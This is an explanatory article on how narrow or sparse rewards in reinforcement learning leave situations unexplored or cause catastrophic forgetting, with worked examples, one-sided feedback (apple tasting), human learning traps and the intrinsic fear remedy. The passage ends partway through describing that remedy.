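# Reinforcement learning from a narrow reward and the situations it leaves unlearned or forgotten

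## What are a narrow reward and catastrophic forgetting?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, called an agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward over time. Researchers have used the method to build programs that play board games and video games, to control robots, and to adjust language models after their initial training.

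An agent of this kind gathers its own training data, because it sees only the results of its own actions. The choice of reward therefore affects what the agent experiences as well as what it aims for. This matters most with a narrow reward, which responds to one kind of outcome and gives no signal about the others. The agent may never learn to handle a situation because it never tries it. It may also learn to handle a situation well, then lose the skill after that situation stops coming up. When a neural network loses a learned ability severely in this way, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting. The two failures are distinct even when they lead to the same outcome, such as a crash, because an agent cannot forget a situation it has never seen.

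### The loop of state, action, reward and update

Imagine a small wheeled robot that drives around a yard full of roads. Some roads bend left and some bend right, and the robot chooses which to take at each fork. Its owner gives it a reward of 1 for each completed right turn. Everything else earns 0, including a well-driven left turn, a slide onto the grass in a left bend, and standing still.

Training runs in a loop. The robot starts in a state, which is the parts of its current situation that affect what happens next, such as its position on the road, its speed and the curve of the road ahead. Its policy, the rule for choosing an action in each state, picks one of the available actions, such as steering left, steering right or going straight. A policy usually consists of probabilities, so the same state can lead to different actions. The environment then moves the robot into a new state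 and returns a reward, and the learning algorithm updates the policy to make actions that led to more reward more likely. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls one pass through the loop a transition and writes it as a list of state, action, reward and next state.

Actions often pay off late. Many methods therefore also learn a value function, an estimate of the total future reward that follows from a state or an action. The usual total gives less weight to later rewards:

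G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ is the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor, γ, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a right turn that the robot completes two steps from now adds 0.81 to the total, and one completed twenty steps from now adds about 0.12. Suppose one branch of a fork enters a right bend almost immediately, and the other reaches a right bend only after a long left one. The first branch has a higher value, so an agent that follows its value estimates will take it.

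By the same arithmetic, a narrow reward does not by itself stop the robot from learning left bends. If every route to a right turn included a left bend, the robot would have to master left bends to earn any reward, and the value function would come to assign them value even though the owner doesn't reward them directly. The robot in the yard has a problem because the forks let it collect its whole reward without left bends.

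### Why the agent's choices decide its data

In supervised learning, the more common kind of machine learning, a program learns from a collection of examples with the right answers attached. A wrong answer on one example has no effect on which example comes next. Reinforcement learning lacks this separation, and the formula for the probability of a whole run makes the difference visible:

P(run) = p(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × p(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × p(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

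The terms in p are the environment's probabilities for each starting state and for each next state after a given action. The terms in π are the policy's probabilities of choosing each action. A run's probability includes a factor from the policy at every step, so a policy that gives the left-hand road zero probability at every fork also gives zero probability to every run in which the robot turns off that way. If all the left bends lie down those roads, the training data will contain none of them, however long training lasts. The coverage of the data is the range of states and actions they contain.

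Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind gave an example very close to the robot's in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013). They trained a neural network to play seven video games from the pixels on the screen. They noted that if the action with the highest estimated value is to move left, samples from the left-hand side will dominate the training data, and if the best action then switches to the right, the data will switch too. They warned that such feedback loops could leave the network stuck in a poor solution or even make its estimates diverge.

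Their warning concerned learning from on-policy data, meaning experience that the policy being trained has just produced. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes this as a tight coupling, in which every update relies entirely on fresh data from the newest version of the policy. Mnih and colleagues loosened the coupling with a replay buffer, which stores past experience so that the algorithm can train on it again. But a buffer that the agent fills for itself holds only what earlier versions of the agent did, so if none of them ever took a road that bends left, the buffer contains no examples of left bends.

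### What "one-directional" can mean

People may mean any of three things when they call a reward or its feedback one-directional, and each leaves a different gap in what the agent learns.

A narrow reward leaves some behaviour unscored. In the yard, the robot earns 0 for a left bend whether it drives the bend cleanly or ends up on the grass. Apart from any right turns that follow, the reward gives the algorithm no way to tell the good attempt from the bad one. *Reinforcement Learning* describes a standard set-up with this property, in which the reward is 1 if the agent reaches a particular goal state and 0 otherwise. That reward is usually also sparse, meaning that it is zero at almost every step, but a reward can have one property without the other. In a yard with a right bend every few metres, the robot's reward is narrow but fairly frequent. A single score at the end of a long game is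 sparse, but it may depend on everything the player did.

With one-sided feedback, an agent sees the outcomes of only some of its decisions. A bank finds out whether an applicant will repay a loan only if it grants the loan. Similarly, if the robot stops before a bend and waits for its owner to carry it across, it doesn't find out whether it could have driven the bend, so a mistaken decision to stop goes uncorrected. This would be true even if the owner rewarded left and right turns equally.

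A reward can also rise in one direction across every state the agent usually visits. Suppose the owner rewards the robot for staying near the middle of the road, on left and right bends alike, but trains it where nearly every road curves right. In almost every state it meets, steering right then brings more reward than steering left, so a policy of always steering right gets nearly as much reward as one that takes account of the road. The problem comes from combining this reward with the states the robot visits. Rewarding more kinds of outcome would not help, because the existing reward would already be lower for this policy at the first left bend.

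A narrow reward can cause this last condition by itself. Once the robot has learned to take the right-hand road at each fork, it mostly encounters right bends, where steering more to the right always seems correct.

### Lookup tables and neural networks

Whether an agent can forget a left bend by practising right ones depends on how it stores what it has learned. The simplest store is a lookup table with a separate entry for each state, or for each pair of state and action. An update after a right bend changes the entry for that right bend and leaves the entries for left bends as they were. An entry that the robot has never visited keeps its starting value. A robot with a table can therefore fail to learn about left bends, but practice elsewhere cannot wear away what it knows about them. (Its entries can go out of date if somebody rebuilds the road, which is another matter.)

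Tables work poorly when there are many states. Mnih and colleagues' network took in four frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers, and a table would need an entry for every combination of those numbers that might occur. They called estimating each case separately "totally impractical" because nothing learned in one case carries over to another. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) also abandons tables because they have no direct way of generalising beyond the data the agent has observed.

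A neural network does generalise, because it computes its output for every state from one set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Changing the weights after one right bend also changes the output for other right bends, including some that the robot has not met. Unfortunately, it may change the output for left bends as well. When training on one input changes the network's output for another, this is called interference. French (1997), in *Pseudo-recurrent connectionist networks*, put lookup tables and networks at opposite ends of a scale. Tables are completely stable when new information arrives but cannot generalise, while standard networks generalise because their internal representations overlap, and lose old information for the same reason.

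The side effect can also be helpful. *Forgetting is Everywhere* (2025) contrasts forgetting with backward transfer, where learning on new data improves performance on past tasks. For example, a robot that learns to slow down before right bends may also get better at driving left bends. Finding out which effect is larger in a given case requires measurement.

Two papers on models of human memory brought catastrophic forgetting to general notice: McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990), *Connectionist models of recognition memory*. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, recounts that McCloskey and Cohen taught a network 17 sums that involve adding one, then trained it on 17 that involve adding two. Its score on the old sums fell from 100% to 20% within five learning trials, to 1% after ten, and to 0% by the fifteenth. Ratcliff found the same rapid loss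 of well-learned material in networks of several types and sizes. Both papers suggested that the underlying cause was the use of a single set of shared weights for everything a network learns.

The term has since spread beyond psychology, and *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it for any machine learning model that loses previously acquired knowledge after learning new information. McCloskey and Cohen removed the old sums from their network's training data themselves, but a reinforcement learning agent can cause the same kind of change through its own policy. Left bends can drop out of its training data without anyone deciding that they should.

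### Telling the two failures apart

Two robots that have both finished training in the yard might each complete 3 left bends out of 100. The first began with random weights, discovered right turns early and hardly ever took a left-hand road. The second had learned to drive from a human driver's examples and managed 90 left bends in 100 before it went through the same training for right turns. Because their final scores are the same, the way to tell whether a robot forgot a situation or never learned it is to measure its performance there at several points during training and see whether it was ever good.

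In practice, this means saving copies of the policy at intervals, placing each copy at the entrance to a set of left bends, and counting how many it completes with learning turned off. The training reward can't replace this count because it never included left bends, so it may rise steadily for both robots throughout training.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Forgetting in Deep Learning Beyond Continual Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes a common formal measure of forgetting that follows the same idea. A model learns a series of tasks one after another. For each task, its performance just after learning that task is subtracted from its performance on the same task after the last one, and the differences are averaged. In reinforcement learning, performance is the reward the agent collects on the task, so forgetting appears as a fall in reward. A robot that kept its skill at left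 bends and a robot that never had any would both show a difference of zero, so the performance levels must be reported along with the difference. The measure also assumes a known moment at which the model learned each task. The robot in the yard has no such moment, which is one more reason to measure repeatedly.

The faster a skill can vanish, the more often it needs to be measured. McCloskey and Cohen's network lost most of its old sums within five trials, and a robot might learn left bends and lose them again between two widely spaced measurements, so that it looked as though it had never learned them. Relearning offers a second check. French's review describes Hetherington and Seidenberg's "savings" measure, which records how long a network takes to relearn the old material. Some networks that seemed to have forgotten everything relearned it very quickly, so part of the knowledge must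 have survived in the weights. Quick relearning is therefore evidence that the robot once had the skill, but slow relearning proves little, because later work found that less of the knowledge often survives.

A network may also cope with left bends it has never met, thanks to what it learned elsewhere, and then lose this ability through further training. Measurements would show a real decline, but the lost ability would have come from generalisation rather than from experience of left bends.

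In *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft* (2020), agents learned to play the computer game first by supervised training and then by reinforcement learning on a chain of sub-tasks. The second stage is an example of fine-tuning, the further training of a model that has already learned from other data or tasks. Afterwards the agents completed the early sub-tasks more often and the later ones significantly less often. This decline could in principle mean that the agents reached the later sub-tasks less often, but that is less likely because they had improved at the early ones. The paper attributes the decline to catastrophic forgetting of sub-tasks that the agents seldom encountered. It happened even though the reward grew exponentially along the chain and was therefore largest for the later sub-tasks.

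## Why does an agent learn nothing about situations it never tries?

A learning algorithm computes each update from the states a robot visited, the actions it chose there and the rewards it received. If the robot has never taken a left-hand road, this record contains no left bends, so the robot gets no training in driving one.

### What goes into an update

Policy-gradient methods, a large family of reinforcement learning algorithms, adjust the policy directly. In the simplest version, the algorithm goes back over a finished run and makes this change for every step in it:

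change in θ = α × G × ∇ log π(a|s)

Here θ is the set of numbers that determine the policy, α is a small step size, and G is the total reward that followed the action. The last factor is a gradient, which gives the direction to move θ to make action a more likely in state s. The larger the reward that followed an action, the more the update raises that action's probability.

Suppose the policy has one number, called a preference, for each road at a fork, and turns the two preferences into probabilities. Both preferences start at 0, so each road has a probability of 50%. The robot goes right and completes a right turn two steps later, so with a discount factor of 0.9, G is 0.81. With α at 0.1, the update adds 0.1 × 0.81 × 0.5, or about 0.04, to the right-hand preference and subtracts the same amount from the left-hand one. The probability of going right rises to 52%. The probability of going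 left falls to 48%, even though the robot has never tried that road, because the two probabilities must add up to one.

If G is 0, the change is also 0, so a left bend with no right turn after it adds nothing to the update. Many algorithms first subtract the average reward of recent runs from G, so that a run below the average makes its actions less likely. This doesn't help when every run has earned 0, because the average is then also 0. (The same can happen when a language model attempts a problem several times and every answer is wrong.) If there were a penalty for sliding onto the grass, the bad runs would produce an update.

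A single run depends on luck, but the average over many runs has the same limitation. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, give the average gradient for a policy that keeps a table of preferences:

gradient for (s, a) = d(s) × π(a|s) × A(s,a) / (1 − γ)

The first factor, d(s), is the share of time the policy spends in state s, with later visits counting for less. The advantage, A(s,a), is how much more total reward action a brings than the policy's usual behaviour in that state. If the robot never reaches a state, d(s) is 0 and so is the gradient, however large the advantage of the correct action there.

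The factor π(a|s) also slows the recovery of an action that has become rare. Suppose the robot visits two forks equally often, and the left-hand road is better by the same amount at both. If the robot goes left half the time at the first fork but only once in a hundred visits at the second, the average push towards the left-hand road is about 25 times weaker at the second.

Methods that learn a value function have a similar limitation. A common update changes the estimate for one state and action at a time:

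new Q(s,a) = Q(s,a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

Q(s,a) is the estimated total reward after taking action a in state s, r is the reward just received, and s′ is the state the agent has reached. If every estimate starts at 0 and every reward is 0, the bracketed term in the update is always 0, so no estimate changes. In a neural network, interference can still change the estimates for states the agent has never visited, but only based on rewards earned elsewhere.

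### Ten correct choices in a row

A sparse reward can leave an agent without any useful update for a long time. For example, an agent might move through a corridor with ten forks, each with one correct branch and one wrong one. A wrong choice ends the run with a reward of 0, and ten correct choices earn a reward of 1.

An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or once in 1,024 runs on average. Its chance of no success in 1,000 runs is (1,023/1,024)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 38%. In that case every policy-gradient update has been 0, so the agent starts run 1,001 with its original policy. Doubling the corridor to twenty forks lowers the chance of success to about one in a million per run.

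Learning speeds up after the first success. With the same step size as before and no discounting, one success raises the probability of the correct branch at each fork from 50% to about 52.5%. Across ten forks, this raises the chance of a complete run from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 629, so the next success should come sooner, and the longest wait should be the one before the first reward.

The failed runs contain information. If a run ends at the fourth fork, the branch the agent took there is wrong. An agent that recorded every such branch and never took it again would fail at most ten times and reach the end by its eleventh run. The policy-gradient update loses this information because it multiplies the whole record of a failed run by 0. Using it requires exploration, which means trying actions that do not currently look best to learn what they lead to.

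### What the theory assumes about coverage

Agarwal and colleagues proved that even exact gradients, calculated by averaging over all possible runs, can be almost useless. Giving the agent in the corridor more runs or more computing power may therefore not be enough. They considered a chain of H + 2 states with four actions in each. The agent starts at one end, and the only reward is at the other. Every action has some chance of being chosen, but in every state the action that leads towards the reward has a probability below 1/4. The discount factor is H/(H+1), so future rewards are discounted less steeply in a longer chain.

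Under these assumptions, the size of the gradient is at most (1/3) to the power H/4, but the policy's value is below the best possible value by roughly (H+1)/8 or more. With H at 600, the gradient is smaller than 10⁻⁷¹ while the shortfall is at least 75. An algorithm that stops when the gradient is close to zero would return this policy, even though the policy almost never reaches the reward. Methods that also use the curvature of the value function gain little, because many of the higher derivatives are equally tiny.

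The result applies to methods that search for a policy with a small gradient. Agarwal and colleagues point out that algorithms built to explore can still solve the chain with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with its size.

Changing where the runs begin also helps. Another theorem covers training that starts in every state with some positive probability. Given exact gradients, a small enough step size and a policy stored as a table of preferences, the policy approaches the best possible value from every state. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and the paper left open whether the guarantee holds when training never starts in some states.

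They measure coverage with a ratio. For each state, they divide the share of time a best policy spends there by the probability that training starts there, and then take the largest result. Suppose a best policy spends 20% of its time in one left bend, and 1% of training runs start there. The ratio is then at least 20. For one of the simpler algorithms, their upper limit on the number of updates grows with the square of this ratio, so the limit is 400 times as high at a ratio of 20 as at a ratio of 1. If no run starts in the bend, the ratio is infinite and the limit guarantees nothing.

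The natural policy gradient, another algorithm in the same paper, has a guarantee that doesn't depend on this ratio. It rescales each update to cancel out the effect of how often the policy visits each state. But the guarantee requires the exact advantage of every action in every reachable state, and an agent that learns from its own runs can't directly estimate those advantages for states it never enters.

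These guarantees concern the reward the agent actually receives. In the yard, a policy that avoids left bends may already earn the most reward. Coverage matters there because the owner wants a skill that the reward doesn't require. Starting some runs in left bends would still help, as long as a right turn lies beyond them.

### Why bad first impressions last

An agent can also stop trying something after one unlucky experience. Suppose corridor A always gives a reward of 0.5, while corridor B gives 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. B is better, with an average reward of 0.6. The agent tries each corridor once and is greedy from then on, meaning that it always takes the corridor with the higher average reward so far.

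In 40% of cases, B gives a reward of 0 on the first try. The agent then estimates B at 0 and A at 0.5, so it chooses A. Since A always gives exactly 0.5, the estimate for A never changes, and the agent never tries B again or collects any evidence against choosing A.

The total chance that the agent abandons B is higher than 40%, because it can also do so after a successful first try. If B gives a reward of 1 on that try, the agent continues with it, but a few later zeros can pull B's average below 0.5, and the agent then leaves for good. Treating the difference between B's successes and failures as a random walk gives a total chance of two thirds, even if the agent stays with B whenever the two averages are equal.

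If B instead gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4, it is the worse corridor. In 40% of cases it still gives that reward on the first try, and the agent wrongly prefers it. The agent then keeps going down B, so its estimate moves towards the true average of 0.4. It is certain to switch to A eventually, and on average it needs only ten more tries. The agent corrects an overestimate because it keeps trying the option, which it stops doing when its estimate is too low.

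Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this asymmetry the hot stove effect. The name recalls Mark Twain's remark that a cat which has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, or on a cold one either. Denrell and March offered the effect as another explanation for why people and organisations seem to dislike risk and resist change. Learners who repeat what has worked will be biased against risky and unfamiliar options, even if they don't dislike risk itself. The greedy agent in the corridors, for example, often ends up with the safe 0.5 instead of the better gamble, although its rule takes no account of risk.

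According to the same paper, slower or less precise learning makes a learner less likely to reject a good option too early, but more likely to persist with a bad one. If the agent tried corridor B twenty times before judging it, its chance of wrongly preferring A at that point would fall from 40% to about 13%. But if B were the worse corridor, the agent would still try it twenty times before rejecting it.

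Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the argument about this bias to learners who still sample an option they think is inferior, but less often. Their underestimates then rest on less evidence than their overestimates do, so they correct the underestimates more slowly.

Frequent rewards can make the problem worse. *The road not taken*, a paper on how false impressions persist, describes an experiment by Harris and colleagues in which people chose repeatedly between two identical options. The experimenters first presented one option more often, which gave people the false impression that the options differed. When each choice had a 25% chance of a good outcome, people then sampled both options fairly evenly and corrected the mistake. When the chance was 75%, they tended to settle on one option early and keep the false impression to the end. A robot in a yard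 full of right turns resembles the second group because its reward also arrives often.

### Learning traps in people

In the corridor example, the false belief begins with bad luck, but false beliefs can also form without it. In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) use the term learning trap for a stable false belief that persists despite extensive experience, and show how one can arise when a learner pays attention to too few features.

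Rich and Gureckis had described this trap in an earlier paper, *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (2015). In that experiment, 101 people recruited online played a beekeeper who visits hives. The cartoon bees differed in four features (legs, body pattern, wings and antennae), each with two versions, which made 16 varieties. One combination of two of these features marked a bee as dangerous, so four of the 16 varieties were dangerous.

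On each of 64 trials, a person saw a bee and chose to harvest honey or avoid the hive. Harvesting from friendly bees earned 2 cents, harvesting from dangerous bees cost 10 cents, and avoiding the hive earned nothing. One group found out whether the bee was friendly or dangerous only if they harvested. The other group found out after either choice. Both groups then took a test without feedback.

The group with full feedback chose correctly on 81.5% of test trials, compared with 71.5% for the group that learned only from harvesting. By the end of training, both groups rarely harvested from dangerous bees, but they differed in how often they harvested from friendly ones. The choices of the group that learned only from harvesting also matched a one-feature rule more closely, such as avoiding every striped bee when only striped bees with double wings were dangerous.

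Such a rule is hard to escape because it prevents every sting, but it also turns away four friendly varieties along with the four dangerous ones. Over one round of all 16 varieties, it earns 16 cents, while the correct rule earns 24. A person who follows it never sees a loss and gets no sign of the 8 cents they missed.

The two groups did not differ significantly in the points they earned on the test, partly because a few people with full feedback harvested from nearly every hive and lost points as a result. People with restricted feedback estimated that 35.8% of hives were dangerous, while those with full feedback estimated 28.2%, and the true figure was 25%. The difference between the groups' estimates narrowly missed statistical significance.

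In the same paper, Rich and Gureckis simulated a similar task using ALCOVE, a model of human category learning that gradually shifts attention towards useful features. The model fell into the trap when it received feedback only on the options it approached. It avoided the trap when it received feedback on the same proportion of trials, picked at random. The model had as much information in both conditions, but in the first its own choices determined which cases that information covered.

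The trap also disappeared when the model could not shift its attention, although it then took longer to learn which options to avoid. So in this simulation, the lasting error required both choice-dependent feedback and a tendency to generalise from a few features. A robot penalised for leaving the road could go wrong in the same way. After sliding off a few wet left bends, it might learn to avoid all left bends and never discover that it could drive the dry ones.

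In the 2018 experiments, people reliably fell into the trap, even when the researchers added measures that their models had predicted would help. In a summary of that work, Bordalo (2025) reports that people who saw only the results of their chosen options acted as if one feature mattered, while people who saw every result acted as if both did. *The role of attentional processes* describes two later experiments with 324 people, in which many participants again adopted a one-feature rule and missed rewards. Age seems to make a difference. According to *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, preschool and early school-aged children explored more than adults in a task with a learning trap and understood its true structure better.

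### Feedback only after a yes

The people who learned only from harvesting had one-sided feedback. Learning theorists study this arrangement under the name apple tasting, because a person who throws away an apple never finds out whether it was good. A spam filter is an everyday case, and each round of the problem goes as follows:

1. An email arrives, and the filter examines it.
2. The filter answers yes and delivers the email, or answers no and sends it to the spam folder.
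3. After a yes, the user reads the email and the filter receives the correct label. After a no, it usually receives nothing, because few people check their spam folders.

Both kinds of mistake matter, but the filter gets feedback on only one. The user notices delivered spam but doesn't see the genuine emails the filter hides, so that error can repeat for years.

Apple tasting differs from the choice between two corridors, where the agent always sees the payment from the one it picks. Bechavod and Roth (2022), in *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback*, explain that answering yes reveals the true label, so the agent also learns whether a no would have been correct. After answering no, it learns nothing, not even whether that answer was correct. The paper's examples include lenders, employers and colleges.

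Helmbold and colleagues, who first studied the problem, proposed to remedy it by taking an algorithm designed for full feedback and randomly changing some of its "no" answers to "yes". Jiang, Jiang and Pacchiano (2020) write in *Learning the Truth From Only One Side of the Story* that the chance of such a change decreases over time.

Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, report the guarantee that Helmbold and colleagues proved for this approach. Suppose that with full feedback, the original algorithm would wrongly say yes at most M₊ times and wrongly say no at most M₋ times. Over T rounds of apple tasting, the expected number of mistakes is then at most:

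M₊ + 2√(T × M₋)

A simplified calculation shows where the square root comes from. If the learner changes each no to a yes with probability p, it makes up to about pT extra mistakes by accepting bad cases. It discovers each wrongful no after about 1/p repetitions on average, so these errors add up to about M₋/p mistakes. The sum of pT and M₋/p is smallest when p is √(M₋/T), where it equals 2√(T × M₋).

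For example, if a filter has an M₊ of 10 and an M₋ of 4, the best p over 10,000 emails is 2%, and the guarantee allows up to 410 mistakes, about 4% of the emails. Over a million emails, it allows up to 4,010, about 0.4%. The number of mistakes keeps growing, but the error rate falls towards zero.

### Which one-sided problems remain learnable

Theorists usually call a problem learnable if the error rate can be brought towards zero in this way. Raman and colleagues worked out which problems are learnable under apple tasting when an adversary chooses the cases. They first assumed that some rule in a known collection labels every case correctly. As the number of rounds T grows, the best learner's expected number of mistakes then stays below a fixed limit, grows like √T, or grows in proportion to T. With full feedback, only the first and last of these can occur.

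A problem that is learnable with full feedback is therefore still learnable under apple tasting, but the learner may make more mistakes. Suppose that exactly one sender in an endless supply is genuine. With full feedback, the filter can reject everyone until the genuine sender writes, make one mistake, and classify every sender correctly from then on. With one-sided feedback, it can't discover that mistake without accepting some email from senders who are probably spammers, and the number of mistakes grows like √T. If exactly one sender is a spammer, the filter can accept everyone and make only one mistake, even with one-sided feedback.

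The number of mistakes does not keep growing if the list of possible rules is finite. If the filter is told that there are only 1,000 senders and that one of them is genuine, it can test each sender once and make at most 999 mistakes, however many emails arrive later.

A single rule rarely gets everything right on real data. For problems where none does, Raman and colleagues compared the learner with the best single rule in the collection. The learner's extra mistakes grow roughly as √T, as long as the problem would be learnable with full feedback.

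In *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026) changed one part of the set-up by giving the learner all the cases at the start and letting it choose the order in which to judge them. Their example is a company that has read all its applications and must decide whom to interview. When some rule is always correct, the number of mistakes can follow one of four patterns. It can stay below a fixed limit, grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of cases, grow roughly like the square root of that number, or grow in direct proportion to it.

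Some problems are learnable only if the learner controls the order in which it sees cases. For example, a bank's applicants might repay their loans if their credit score is above an unknown cutoff, and default otherwise. If the bank has all the applications at once, it can start with the highest score and work down, then reject everyone below the first applicant who defaults. That default is its only mistake. If an adversary chooses the order and scores can be arbitrarily close together, the adversary can keep sending applicants whose scores fall in the range where the bank is still unsure. The bank may then keep making mistakes at a steady rate.

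In other problems, choosing the order helps little. Suppose there are 100 groups of 100 identical cases, and at most one group is good. If the learner tests one case from every group, it makes about 100 mistakes. If it skips a group that is good, it misses 100 good cases. Either way, the loss is about 100 cases, the square root of the 10,000 total. Devale and colleagues trace this pattern to problems that contain arbitrarily large sets of cases where the answer could be no for every case, or yes for just one, which could be any of them. Accepting one case in such a set and finding it bad reveals almost nothing about the others.

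### When a greedy learner succeeds

The guarantees above require a learner that sometimes accepts a case it predicts it should reject, or one that plans its queries. Many practical systems instead act on their current best estimate and retrain on the labels they receive. Jiang and colleagues proved that this greedy approach can fail permanently, even when cases arrive at random and the learner starts with a sample of labelled examples.

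In their proof, one case in ten belongs to a group that has no features in common with the rest, so data about the rest don't help in judging it. The group's true average is just above the cutoff for a yes. Suppose a bank has seen 100 loans to such a group, and the group's average is above the cutoff by a tenth of the typical random variation between loans. The bank's estimate then has about a 16% chance of falling below the cutoff. If it does, the bank rejects everyone in the group from then on and gets no more data about them. Its losses grow as long as it keeps lending. Jiang and colleagues warn that such errors could systematically disadvantage a minority group.

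Their own solution is to approve a loan whenever the estimate plus a margin for uncertainty exceeds the cutoff. The margin is wide for a group with few past loans and narrows as data come in, so the bank does most of its testing on the groups it knows least about.

Greedy learning does work in some settings. Jiang and colleagues cite a study by Sculley in which a simple greedy strategy filtered spam more effectively than the random yes answers of Helmbold and colleagues. Harris, Podimata and Wu (2023), in *Strategic Apple Tasting*, cite theoretical work that may help explain such results. If the incoming cases are varied enough, a greedy learner can do well without deliberate exploration, because the cases it accepts also teach it about those it would reject. A bank might learn about young applicants with high incomes from its loans to other young people and to other high earners. But it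 can't learn this way about the isolated group in Jiang and colleagues' proof, because that group's features appear in none of the other loans.

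## Why does an agent lose what it knew about situations it no longer meets?

A robot that could already drive left bends stops practising them once its policy favours the right-hand road at every fork. The updates it makes after right bends then damage its steering in left ones. The lack of practice alone would do no harm, because a network's weights stay the same until an update changes them.

### How practice in one bend changes another

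Let f(x) be a network's output for state x, such as a steering command. A training step on x moves the weights, w, so that this output comes closer to a target:

change in w = α × error × ∇f(x)

The error is the target minus the current output, and α is the step size. The gradient, ∇f(x), lists how strongly the output for x responds to each weight. The output for a second state, x′, has its own gradient. To find how far the step moves that second output, multiply the change in each weight by the response of f(x′) to that weight, and add up the results:

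change in f(x′) = α × error × [∇f(x′) · ∇f(x)]

The term in brackets is the overlap of the two gradients, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. The formula is exact if the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. For a neural network, it is a good approximation when the steps are small. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, derive the formula for both value functions and policies.

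Suppose the robot's steering rule has only two weights. Its inputs are two numbers, called features, that describe the road. They are (1, 0.5) in a right bend and (0.5, 1) in a left bend. The rule multiplies each feature by its weight and adds the products. The robot steers right if the sum is positive and left if it is negative. With weights of 2 and −2, the sum is +1 in the right bend and −1 in the left bend, so the robot steers correctly in both.

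For a rule like this, the gradient is simply the list of features. The right bend's gradient overlaps with itself by 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, and with the left bend's gradient by 1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. Training on right bends therefore moves the left-bend output 80% as far as it moves the right-bend output, and in the same direction. If harder steering gets the robot round right bends sooner, training will keep pushing the right-bend output up:

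| Weights | Output in the right bend | Output in the left bend |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −2) | +1 | −1 |
| (2.8, −1.6) | +2 | −0.2 |
| (3.6, −1.2) | +3 | +0.6 |

At +2, the robot barely turns in a left bend. Beyond +2.25, it steers the wrong way, although it has not met a left bend since training began.

The rule can represent both skills. Weights of about 4.67 and −3.33 would give +3 in the right bend and still give −1 in the left one. Training on right bends alone doesn't find these weights, because nothing in the data favours them over (3.6, −1.2).

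Training on right bends doesn't change the left-bend output if the right-bend output already equals its target, because the error is 0 and no weight changes. The left-bend output also stays the same if the overlap is 0. This would happen with the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), because each weight would affect the output for only one kind of bend. Lookup tables avoid interference in this way. The overlap can also be negative, and training on right bends would then make the robot steer further left in left bends.

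In reinforcement learning, the error seldom settles at 0 because a value function's target includes the network's own estimate for the next state, which shifts with every update. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) measured the resulting policy changes in a deep Q-network (DQN), the kind of agent that Mnih and colleagues trained on video games. In a typical run, a single update changed the action with the highest estimated value in about 10% of all states. Tang and Berseth add that these side effects can compound, since altered values change the policy, and both then distort the next update.

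*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* reports that reducing this churn can lower performance, and that an agent with enough churn doesn't need deliberately random actions, because the changes already lead it to try different things. Churn also does little lasting damage in states the agent still visits, because a bad change there produces an error that the next updates correct. States the agent no longer visits produce no errors to learn from, so changes there can accumulate.

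### An agent that walks off a hill

In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) built a game that shows the effects of this process. They released the first version in 2016, when DQNs were still fairly new.

The game, Adventure Seeker, places a player on a hill that slopes up to the right. The player's position is a number between 0 and 1, and each run starts at a random point between 0.25 and 0.75. On every turn the player moves left or right by 0.01, and the game adds random noise of about the same size. The reward for the turn equals the player's position, so it increases as the player climbs. If the position goes above 1 or below 0, the player falls off and the run ends.

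A player can solve the game with a single threshold by going right when below it and left when above it. A player who hovers around 0.9 earns about 0.9 per turn for as long as the run lasts. A player who always goes right from 0.5 reaches the edge after about 50 turns, with a total reward of less than 40.

The DQN had one hidden layer of 128 units. It quickly learned a good policy and stayed away from the edge. With further training, however, it lost this behavior and went right in every state, so it fell off again.

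Lipton and colleagues attribute the collapse to changes in the training data. While the agent still falls off the edge, its replay buffer contains falls, and the updates lower the value of going right near the edge. Once the agent avoids the edge, new experience gradually replaces the falls in the buffer. The remaining experience comes from the slope, where being further right always brings more reward, as steering right does for a robot that meets only right bends. According to the interference formula, training on those states can also raise the value of going right near the edge, and the buffer no longer contains falls that would lower it again.

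A bigger buffer slows this down but doesn't stop it. Suppose an agent falls 100 times in its first 10,000 steps and never falls again, and its buffer keeps every step. Falls make up 1% of the buffer after 10,000 steps but only 0.01% after a million. If each update uses 32 examples drawn at random, only about one update in 300 will then include a fall. A heavier penalty for falling has the same problem, because it affects only the updates that include a fall.

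Lipton and colleagues found a similar pattern in Cart-Pole, a standard test in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The agent earns 1 for each step on which the pole stays up and the cart stays on the screen. It fails if the pole falls to either side or the cart runs off either edge. A perfect policy would never fail, but the DQN's failure rate levelled off above zero.

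### Intrinsic fear

Their remedy, intrinsic fear, stores the danger in a separate network. This second network, the fear model, estimates the probability that a state will lead to a catastrophe within a set number of steps, called the fear radius. It learns as follows:

1. When a catastrophe happens, the algorithm puts the states just before it, up to the fear radius, into a danger buffer. It puts earlier states from the same run into a safe buffer.
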